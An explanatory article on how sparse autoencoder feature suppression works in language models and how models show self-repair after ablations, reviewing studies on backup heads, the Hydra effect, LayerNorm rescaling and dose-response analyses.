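# How language models compensate when sparse autoencoder interventions suppress features they use

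## How sparse autoencoder features are suppressed

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into pieces they can name, called features. One feature may be active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, another on bugs in computer code, another on Chinese. Each feature corresponds to a quantity inside the model, so a researcher can lower it while the model is running and see how the behaviour that the feature seemed to support changes. Here, suppression means any intervention that lowers a feature.

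When researchers suppress a feature, the associated behaviour may disappear, weaken, persist, come back a few sentences later or give way to a different style of answer. Sometimes the text breaks down altogether. Whether several of these outcomes count as compensation depends on what the researchers took away, and describing a feature as "removed" can be misleading about that.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

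A language model turns each token, a word or fragment of a word, into a long list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out the picture of this process that interpretability researchers mostly use. The vector at each token is a running sum, called the residual stream. It begins as the embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer reads the sum by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the sum into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.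 The logits determine the probability of each possible next token.

Layers communicate only through this sum, and they only add to it, so what one layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this, clearing space by writing the negative of what they read. An edit to the stream after layer 20 affects layer 21 and everything above it. Layers 1 to 20 are unaffected until the edited model produces a different word, which they then receive as input.

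### Features, directions and the unexplained remainder

Write h for the residual stream at one token, after one layer. A sparse autoencoder turns h into a list of activations, one for each feature, and then tries to rebuild h from the list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the two steps in their usual form:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The upper line is the encoder. Its weights W_enc and offsets b_enc are learned in training, and the function σ makes most of the results zero and none negative. The output f contains the activations, which measure how strongly each feature is on. The lower line is the decoder. Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ for feature i. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant b_dec.

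Training balances two goals, reconstructing h closely and keeping few features active at once. Early designs limited the number of active features by penalising the total size of the activations. Two newer designs are TopK, which keeps the k largest activations and discards the rest, and JumpReLU, which discards every activation below a learned threshold. The dictionary usually has many more features than h has dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found fewer than 300 features active on an average token.

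The reconstruction always misses something. Call the difference e, the unexplained remainder, so that

h = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

holds exactly. The remainder can be large. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put it at 1 to 15 percent of the variance in Pythia-70M, a very small model; the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance, which could leave as much as a third outside them. Nor is the remainder idle noise. When Marks and colleagues deleted the remainders from the residual stream, performance on their grammar tasks fell severely, so some of what the model uses must be in there.

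An activation also has no fixed scale, because doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For this reason, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that one unit of activation in one dictionary may not equal one unit in another. The usual remedy is to give every direction length 1, as the formulas below assume.

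People, or more often other language models, label the features after training. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which a language model sees some texts that activate a feature strongly and some that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that the first group has in common. To score the proposal, a model marks new texts for that concept, and its marks are compared with the feature's actual activations. Researchers who already have a concept in mind often collect texts with and without it, then pick the features whose average activation differs most between the two sets. Both methods base the label on what activates the feature, which can be a poor guide to how the feature affects the output.

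Few researchers train their own dictionaries, because good open ones exist. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, partly so that outside researchers could use it to debug model behaviour. It covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of about 16,000 features to a million at selected layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries for seven models in Alibaba's Qwen family. These hold between 32,000 and 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 may be active at a time. Neuronpedia, an open platform, lists both sets alongside others for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone can use it to search more than 50 million features and other vectors, look up a feature and steer a model with it.

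Six of the seven Qwen-Scope models are base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. Researchers regularly apply dictionaries trained on base models to the chat versions, where they may well fit worse and leave a larger remainder. For each chat model, Gemma Scope 2 includes a separate version of its dictionaries adjusted on chat data.

### Ablation, clamping and negative steering

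Zero ablation sets one feature's activation to zero and leaves everything else alone, the remainder included. Rebuild h from the decomposition above with fᵢ = 0, add e back, and every other term cancels:

h′ = h − fᵢdᵢ

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines ablation this way, as a subtraction from the residual stream. Adding the remainder e back matters because feeding the model the edited reconstruction alone would delete both the feature and e, and, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the measured effect would then mix the two. A milder variant, mean ablation, sets the feature to its average activation over a body of text instead of zero.

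Clamping holds the feature at a value v of the researcher's choosing:

h′ = h + (v − fᵢ)dᵢ

Setting v = 0 is equivalent to zero ablation. A negative v adds a negative multiple of the direction, even though the encoder never produces negative activations. Templeton and colleagues tried this on a feature that was active on errors in code. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a program with a bug and clamped the feature to a large negative value, and the model predicted the output the program would have had without the bug.

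Negative steering skips the encoder. It subtracts a fixed amount c of the direction, whatever the feature's activation happens to be:

h′ = h − c dᵢ

The Qwen Team used this kind of steering on a Qwen3 model that had switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt. The team ranked the features by activation on the faulty answer, found a Chinese-language feature near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English.

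All of these edits move h along the feature's direction, but they differ in how far they move it and in whether that distance depends on the text. At a token where the feature is off, zero ablation leaves h unchanged, while negative steering moves it as far as at any other token. Researchers also choose different tokens to edit. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every token. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steered only at the last token of the prompt but ablated at every token except the first. Two experiments described as "suppressing" a feature may therefore have changed the model in rather different ways.

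### An example in two dimensions

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show what an ablation leaves behind. Suppose that h = (4, 3), and that the dictionary has two features with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The encoder gives them activations 2 and 3, and the constant b_dec is zero. Then

ĥ = 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4)

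e = (4, 3) − (3.8, 2.4) = (0.2, 0.6)

The component of h along d₂ is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, which is more than feature 2's activation of 3. Zero ablation of feature 2 subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) from h and leaves (2.2, 0.6), which still has a component of 1.8 along d₂.

Feature 1 contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 of the surviving 1.8 because it points partly in the same direction as feature 2, and the remainder contributes the other 0.6. A later layer that reads the stream along d₂ therefore still receives an input of 1.8, down from 4.8. The encoder, however, might now give feature 2 an activation of 0. For example, an encoder that reads along d₂ with an offset of −1.8 would return 3 before the ablation and 0 after it.

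Now subtract 8 × d₂ instead. The result is (−0.8, −3.4), and its component along d₂ is 4.8 − 8 = −3.2. The later layer receives a fairly strong signal of the opposite sign, which is a different thing from the absence of a signal. Clamping feature 2 to −5 gives the same vector here, because −5 − 3 = −8. The two part ways at a token where the feature is off. Take h = (2, 0), with feature 1 at activation 2, feature 2 at zero and no remainder:

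| Intervention on feature 2 | Component along d₂ where the feature is on (activation 3) | Component along d₂ where the feature is off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Zero ablation | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Clamping to −5 | −3.2 | −3.8 |
| Subtracting 8 × d₂ | −3.2 | −6.8 |

Steering by subtracting 8 × d₂ lowers the component by 8 at both tokens, while clamping lowers it by 8 at the first and by 5 at the second. Steering therefore produces the lowest component, −6.8, at the second token, where the feature was already off.

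### How far an edit takes the model from its natural range

Zero ablation is the gentlest of the three, since a sparse feature is off on most tokens and zero is an ordinary value for it. It can still produce an unusual vector, because features tend to be active together and removing one may leave a combination that no real text would produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that adding the remainder back does not prevent this. The edits are often small, though. Tiwari and colleagues ablated sets of features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from Google, while it judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. The features they picked as relevant accounted for 5.7 percent of the length of h on average. Removing them flipped the model's True/False answer on 13 to 27 percent of the statements, depending on how many features were removed, but every answer was still a valid "True" or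 "False".

Clamping a feature can push its activation outside the natural range, and clamping it to a negative value always does. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to leave this range to get interesting results, and they tried values up to 10 times a feature's observed maximum in either direction. They suspected this was necessary because they were changing one feature without changing several related features that are normally active alongside it. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

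With negative steering everything depends on the size of c relative to h. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured the average length of h on their prompts in three chat models, and chose their coefficients to match:

| Model | Average length of h | Largest coefficient in the main range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1577 | 1000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 |
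| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 |

A coefficient of 10 is a strong intervention in the Llama model and a negligible one in the Qwen model, so the coefficient alone doesn't show how strong an intervention is. Even comparing it with the average length of h can make an intervention look milder than it is. On text that the Qwen model generated, h was only about 840 long, so subtracting 1000 units of a direction there means subtracting a vector longer than h itself. On the prompt, the same subtraction left vectors about one and a half times as long as the originals and turned roughly 50 degrees away from them.

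Guo and colleagues found that, at the median, nearly all of a steering edit lies outside the directions in which h varies across ordinary prompts. But they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and eleven points can span no more than ten dimensions out of thousands, so almost any direction would have fallen outside. They also warn, more usefully, that the size of an edit is a weak guide to its effect. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature barely changed that probability, while ablating another, with an edit a quarter of the size, raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact, as an illustration, but it does show a feature whose net effect on this prompt was to make the right answer less likely.

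## What counts as compensation, and what only looks like it

When a behaviour continues after researchers suppress a feature, the model may not have compensated. According to *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, psychologists tend to suspect compensation when people do better on a task than their limitations would lead one to expect. They generally support this with evidence that those people drew on additional resources, such as brain areas that others do not use for the task. The same two requirements make sense for language models. Researchers need to estimate how far the behaviour should have fallen and find another part of the model that changed.

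Suppression has six outcomes that are worth keeping apart:

| Outcome | Inside the model | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Other routes already supported the behaviour, and they carry on unchanged | The behaviour persists, perhaps more weakly |
| Recruitment | A route that was idle or weak contributes more than before | The behaviour persists, or weakens less than expected |
| Release | A part that opposed the removed signal opposes it less | The same as for recruitment |
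| Behavioural substitution | Support for another style or strategy now outweighs support for the old one | Coherent text in a different style, or a different approach to the task |
| Fallback to the default register | The old style loses support and no other style gains any | Coherent text in the style the model uses when nothing favours another |
| Breakdown | Many parts with no connection to the feature shift as well | Repetition, nonsense, or failure at unrelated tasks |

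Redundancy, recruitment and release explain why a behaviour survived. Substitution, fallback and breakdown describe what the model produces when the behaviour was lost or impaired. Several can occur at once. For example, a part of the model that opposed the behaviour may oppose it less, which preserves some of the behaviour, while the answer still changes style. Only recruitment and release are forms of self-repair, in which later parts of the model adjust their contribution after an ablation and the output changes less than expected.

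### A toy case

Suppose a model shows some behaviour exactly when a single score is positive. Route A contributes +3, route B +2, and an opposing part C −1, so the score is 4. Researchers then ablate A.

| After the loss of A | B | C | Score | Drop from 4 | Made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| B rises (recruitment) | 3.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C stops opposing (release) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

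The behaviour appears in every row, so someone who saw only the model's answers could not tell the rows apart. If nothing else changes, the behaviour persists because B still contributes 2, as it did before, and the model has not compensated.

Even an exact score can have several explanations. Release gives a score of 2 here, but the score would also be 2 if B rose to 3 while C kept opposing, or if A had contributed only 2 to begin with and nothing else had changed. To tell these apart, researchers have to know how much A was contributing and compare B and C before and after the intervention.

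### Measuring self-repair

The last column of the toy case is the usual measure of self-repair:

self-repair = direct contribution of the removed part − observed drop in the output

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures compensation for ablated attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. A head's direct contribution is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, excluding any effect through later layers. In the paper's example, a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. For a sparse autoencoder feature, the direct contribution depends on its activation and on how much its direction overlaps with the one that raises the correct token's logit.

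The result can be negative, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage because later parts perform worse without the removed one. For features from the middle of a model, a negative result may mean very little, since these features often act through later layers. Suppose that a feature adds 0.2 to the logit directly and another 2 through later layers. Ablating it lowers the logit by 2.2, so the measure gives −2. If some later part compensated by adding back 0.5, the measure would still be negative, at −1.5, despite the repair. The measure works best for parts that write mostly directly to the output.

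Measured repair can also be positive when no other part has changed. Just before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. An ablation often shrinks the stream, which reduces the divisor and increases the effect of whatever remains. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits repair into release, the net change in all the other parts, and this rescaling. When ten heads that retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence were ablated in GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97 logits: 0.32 from release, 0.51 from the other parts, and roughly 0.14 from rescaling. The toy case has no rescaling term, but a real measurement does, and without the split one would wrongly attribute the effect of rescaling to some part of the model.

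### Did the other route change?

Removing B as well does not separate redundancy from recruitment. In the toy case, the score ends at −1 and the behaviour disappears whether B had stayed at 2 or risen to 3.5.

The drop caused by removing B is more informative. If B never changes, the drop is 2 both before and after A is lost. If B rises, the drop grows from 2 to 3.5 after A is lost. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this growth to search for backups, and proves that the comparison is sometimes necessary. A backup that does nothing while the main route works can look the same as an irrelevant part when you examine each part separately in the intact model.

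Even so, if removing B does more damage once A is gone, that does not show that B itself changed. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish an ADDER gate, in which losing any route reduces the output, from an OR gate, in which either route is enough by itself. The toy case is an ADDER. In an OR gate, removing B has no effect while A is present but eliminates the output once A is gone, even though B may have been doing exactly the same thing throughout.

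*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it. If only one throw is removed, the bottle still breaks, so neither throw seems to have mattered. Mueller distinguishes this from a case in which Suzy's rock gets there first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had not, and argues that backup heads are like Billy's late rock. Mueller also cautioned that nobody had yet shown the simultaneous kind in a large language model, where the effects of several causes usually add up. Chen and colleagues have since found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, but this doesn't quite settle whether the paths act simultaneously, because a backup that becomes active only after the main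 route is lost would produce the same pattern.

A better test is to hold B at the value it had before the ablation and let the rest of the model run. If B had risen to 3.5, holding it at 2 removes the repair and lowers the score from 2.5 to 1. If B was only redundant, holding it changes nothing. The same test with C in place of B detects release. Gong and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small. Holding the known backup heads at their original outputs lowered performance by about 0.57 logits, so in that model, at least part of the performance that survived the ablation came from heads that had changed.

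### When the style changes

The same arithmetic applies to changes of style. Suppose a personal voice has the score of 4 described above, an impersonal voice scores 1.5, and the model uses whichever voice scores higher. Ablating A lowers the personal voice to 1, so the model switches to the impersonal voice even though that voice's score is still 1.5. The text would read the same if the impersonal voice had started at 0.5 and risen to 1.5 after the ablation.

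Behavioural substitution covers both possibilities, and a fallback to the default register is its simplest form. If the new style is the default, it should also appear when no feature is suppressed and the prompt favours no particular style, and when quite different features are suppressed. A style that appears only after one particular feature is suppressed needs another explanation. Steering sometimes produces fairly specific voices, such as the contemplative one that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen observed in a Qwen model.

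A model that repeats one token endlessly is easy to recognise as broken, but milder damage may produce short, flat or generic answers that could pass for a change of style. To detect milder damage, researchers can test the edited model on unrelated tasks and compare it with a matched random control, which is the same intervention with random features or random directions of equal size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that, in all three of their models, feature directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks at a level of distortion where random directions did not. A feature may therefore do more harm than a random direction for reasons unrelated to its label, so randomly chosen features are a stricter control than random directions.

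### Whether repair has a purpose

*Neural capacity limits on the responses to memory interference during working memory*, a study of ageing, points out that the concept of compensation implies a need for something to be compensated for. In everyday use it implies rather more: that the system registers a loss and acts to make it good. A model can show self-repair without anything of the kind. Give B and C in the toy case these fixed rules:

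B = 3.5 − A/2

C = −A/3

When A is 3, the rules give B = 2 and C = −1. When A is 0, they give B = 3.5 and C = 0. The table above needed only one of B and C to change at a time, but in either case the part applies the same rule to a different input, and the rule includes nothing about damage.

Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally. They changed their minds because of the rescaling, which is a side effect of how the model normalises its activity. They suspect that other cases may also be by-products, because ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. They also speculate about why a model's ordinary workings might look like repair. Perhaps several heads in different layers can do the same job, and the first to do it writes a signal that stops the others. Without that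 head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. But they had the impression that some basic kinds of head receive no repair at all, which counts against this explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that deleting a component tests only one point, so it cannot distinguish a later component that switches on after the loss from one that always responds in proportion. In four chat models, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's judgement that a statement was true or false. They varied the dose by moving this signal in steps from its normal value, through neutral, to its opposite. Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably. A straight line fitted to the responses at three doses predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9 percent of each component's range.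 Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of a coupling that existed before the intervention.

That is decent evidence against a sudden switch, though only on one task and at one answer token. It is weaker evidence for a straight line, since a gentle curve predicted the extra doses better. Even when a part follows a fixed rule, its compensation counts as release here only if the part was opposing the behaviour beforehand. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small together contributed +0.57 logits before the ablation and +1.68 after it. Those heads were already supporting the behaviour, so this is recruitment, even though Ahmad and colleagues found that several of them follow a straight line.

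### Recomputation and relearning

The model's weights are frozen during an ordinary suppression experiment. The model computes its downstream activations from the altered residual stream, so if another feature becomes more active in response, it does so on the first pass, and repetition doesn't strengthen the effect. Once researchers lift the suppression, the same input gives the same result as before. Any route that appears during suppression was therefore already available in the weights, even if the intact model used it little.

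Recomputation can compensate for narrow deletions. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their activity through the same layers several times. In one of them, Ouro, deleting a single concept's direction during the second loop left every previously correct answer correct, because the later loops derived the concept again. The later loops could not restore everything after a wider deletion, which removed ten directions.

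Retraining is different because it changes the weights and can create a computational pathway that did not exist before. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They then zeroed the weights of the half of its neurons most closely tied to place names. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. The concept had moved towards earlier layers and to neurons that had previously responded to similar concepts.

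Before retraining, the frozen network showed no comparable recovery, with a score of 0.034. The result is less clear in a second model, DistilGPT2. Removing the supposed concept neurons lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking had evidently missed much of what the task depended on in that model.

A model that relearns a task may recover its original mechanism instead of forming a new one. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 small further on a task of completing sentences with the right name. A backup head began to contribute regularly, and its contribution to the logit rose from 0.4 to 1.8. They also trained copies of the model on corrupted examples until the heads that normally copy the name stopped doing so. When they retrained these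 copies on correct examples, the original mechanism came back.

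## Self-repair after parts of a model are ablated

The backup heads mentioned above come from the first study of self-repair in a language model, published in 2022. Until 2024, researchers studied self-repair by removing attention heads and whole layers rather than sparse autoencoder features, and they used models that are small or old by today's standards. Researchers still disagree about the mechanisms this early work uncovered. Ahmad and colleagues have since proposed a single rule to explain them all.

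### The name-completion task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that repeat one of two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the paper called the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 percent of 100,000 sentences, with an average gap of 3.56 across all of them. The task became a standard test case, and researchers have also used it to study sparse autoencoder features, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

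Wang and colleagues' explanation involves 26 heads but only a few steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Three name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it into the output. Two more heads, the negative name movers, also attend to that name but lower its logit.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once to check that they had missed nothing. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name to copy but keeps the information that a name should come next. The gap between the two names shrank by only 5 percent, because other heads were now writing the correct name. They picked the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name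 movers.

Four of these eight heads already resembled name movers in the intact model, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied "John", the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of the negative name movers, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), does on text in general. If earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already occurred in the text, head 10.7 attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the early layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's effect on ordinary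 web text.

In the name task, head 10.7 likewise suppresses the name that the name movers predict. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so the head has less to suppress and opposes the correct answer less. McDougall and colleagues compared every later head's contribution before and after the ablation, and attributed 39 percent of the self-repair to the two negative heads. The backup heads had not opposed the answer much before the ablation, but began to support it afterward. Self-repair in this one small model, on this one task, therefore involved both the release of negative heads and the recruitment of backup heads.

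### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that self-repair does not require dropout by finding it in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways: its direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, and the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, since an ablation also damages whatever later layers build on the missing output, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

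McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and compared the direct contribution of every later layer before and after. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The late MLP layers, which push the top answer down in the intact model (McGrath and colleagues call this erasure), pushed less hard after the ablation.

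In the middle layers, where the two responses were strongest, they together restored about 70 percent of the loss. The study also fitted a straight line between an ablated layer's direct contribution and the compensation that followed. At layer 23 of 32, the line explained 92 percent of the variance, which measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from weaker erasure in the MLPs. The best-known number for the Hydra effect therefore mostly describes this weaker erasure, although the name suggests that other components take over for the ablated one.

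McGrath and colleagues did not determine exactly what layer 20 had replaced. It may have restored only layer 18's direct effect on the answer, or it may also have supplied intermediate information that later layers would have taken from layer 18.

### Partial and noisy repair on ordinary text

Both of these tasks are narrow, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they averaged over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct contribution was largest, to measure the head's main function rather than noise. In every model, self-repair offset some of the loss from ablating many of the later-layer heads, but seldom all of it.

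Self-repair also varied widely around these averages. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and exceed the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the model predicted the next token better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M often made a large direct contribution, but the size of that contribution had no clear relation to the drop after the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules, but they identified two mechanisms behind part of it.

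### Rescaling by LayerNorm

The rescaling described earlier comes from an operation called LayerNorm, or a simpler relative called RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Write r for the final residual stream and L for the direction that raises the correct token's logit. Leaving aside constants,

logit = (r · L) / S

An ablation in the last layer changes r by some vector ΔH and changes S to S′. The new logit is (r + ΔH) · L / S′. Let ΔDE stand for the change in the head's direct contribution, measured with the old divisor, so that ΔDE = (ΔH · L) / S. Then the change in the logit is

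Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If S stays the same, only ΔDE remains. If the ablation shortens the residual stream vector, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the left-hand term adds back a fraction of the entire logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so it drops by 0.31 instead of the expected 0.5. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair, although no later component has changed its output.

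The stream usually gets shorter, probably because a head that strongly predicts the next word points in a similar direction to the other components that predict it. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head in Pythia-160M in three ways. S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of the selected tokens when the replacement was the head's output from unrelated text, on 99 percent when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero. In this model, no attention or MLP layer follows a head in the last layer, so any repair must come from rescaling. Setting a helpful last-layer head to zero still sometimes raised the correct token's logit. But rescaling also multiplies the scores of the competing tokens, so by itself it generally cannot make the correct token the top prediction again.

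Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, but treat the figure as a rough indication. Some tokens gave enormous percentages, so they limited every value to between 0 and 100 before averaging. They point out that the resulting average of 30 percent might also mean that rescaling made up for more than the head's direct contribution in 30 percent of cases. The paper also describes the figure as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity from a share of the direct contribution.

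### Anti-erasure neurons

The other mechanism is a finer-grained version of what McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron that responds to it subtracts 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If the neuron's −0.7 depends entirely on the early component, ablating that component removes both contributions. The logit then falls by only 0.3 instead of 1, so the measured self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure, which is release in the terms used here.

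A few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a particular head in Llama-7B, the single most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10 percent of the head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. Which neuron helped most depended on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

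These few neurons may not account for the whole repair. Roughly 40 percent of the layer's neurons also changed slightly, in both directions, and many of their changes cancelled out. The contributions of the few neurons that helped most, out of thousands, can therefore add up to more than the total repair.

In another experiment, they found a hint that such responses are gradual. They added a multiple of one GPT-2 Medium head's output to that head's own input. The larger the multiple, the less the head then contributed.

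### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues used this kind of gradual variation as a measuring scale. They asked the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether short statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. They kept the pairs that each model classified correctly, between 478 and 598 per model, and measured how much higher the logit was for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

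Take a neuron with an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 4, favours neither verdict. On the true statement, a dose of λ = 1 leaves the neuron at 6, λ = 0 sets it to 4, and λ = −1 sets it to 2, the value that belongs to the opposite verdict. In general,

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own, here −4. Solving for λ gives the dose that corresponds to fixing the neuron at any value v:

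λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Zero ablation of this neuron is therefore a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which goes well past a full inversion. On the false partner, Δ is +4, so the same ablation is a dose of +2 and doubles the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose becomes large wherever the two activations are close together, and Ahmad and colleagues observed magnitudes as large as 5.1. For a sparse autoencoder feature that is on for one statement and off for its partner, zero ablation gives a dose of exactly −1 where the feature was on and changes nothing where it was off.

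The core, the set of neurons that carry the verdict, consists of one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Fully inverting the core reduced the margin by 52.7 percent in Llama, 53.9 in Gemma, 54.9 in Qwen and 56.6 in Mistral. The remaining margin still favoured the correct verdict on average.

### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues held the core at a chosen dose and measured what other units contributed. They call these units directions because each writes along a fixed direction in the residual stream. Most are MLP neurons, and the rest are pieces of attention heads or MLP layers. None are sparse autoencoder features. They replaced each unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core at the matching dose. The resulting drop in the margin is the unit's contribution E, which is positive if the unit supports the verdict and negative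 if it opposes it. Unlike the direct contributions in the earlier studies, E includes effects that pass through later layers.

Their law is a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes when the core is neutral, on the basis of information that reaches it by other routes. The slope γ measures how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through this unit, and with what sign. A unit with a positive slope is a relay: it passes the core's signal on, so it contributes less as the core weakens. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which pushes against whatever the core is signalling. These are four of the fitted lines:

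| Unit | γ | Core intact (λ = 1) | Core neutral (λ = 0) | Core inverted (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight neuron in Qwen | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Counterweight neuron in Llama | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Relay neuron in Qwen | +0.049 | +0.198 | +0.149 | +0.100 |
| Attention direction in Mistral, labelled a counterweight | −0.083 | +0.219 | +0.302 | +0.385 |

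Compared with the intact model, a unit's contribution changes by γ(λ − 1). When the core goes from intact to neutral, the Qwen counterweight gains 1.162 logits. Someone who saw only the ablation would record this gain as self-repair, but the neuron still opposes the verdict, only less strongly. The Llama neuron does start pushing towards the right verdict, at a dose of about −0.47, because the core then signals the wrong verdict and the neuron still pushes against the core. This can look like a rescue, even though the neuron's linear relationship to the core hasn't changed.

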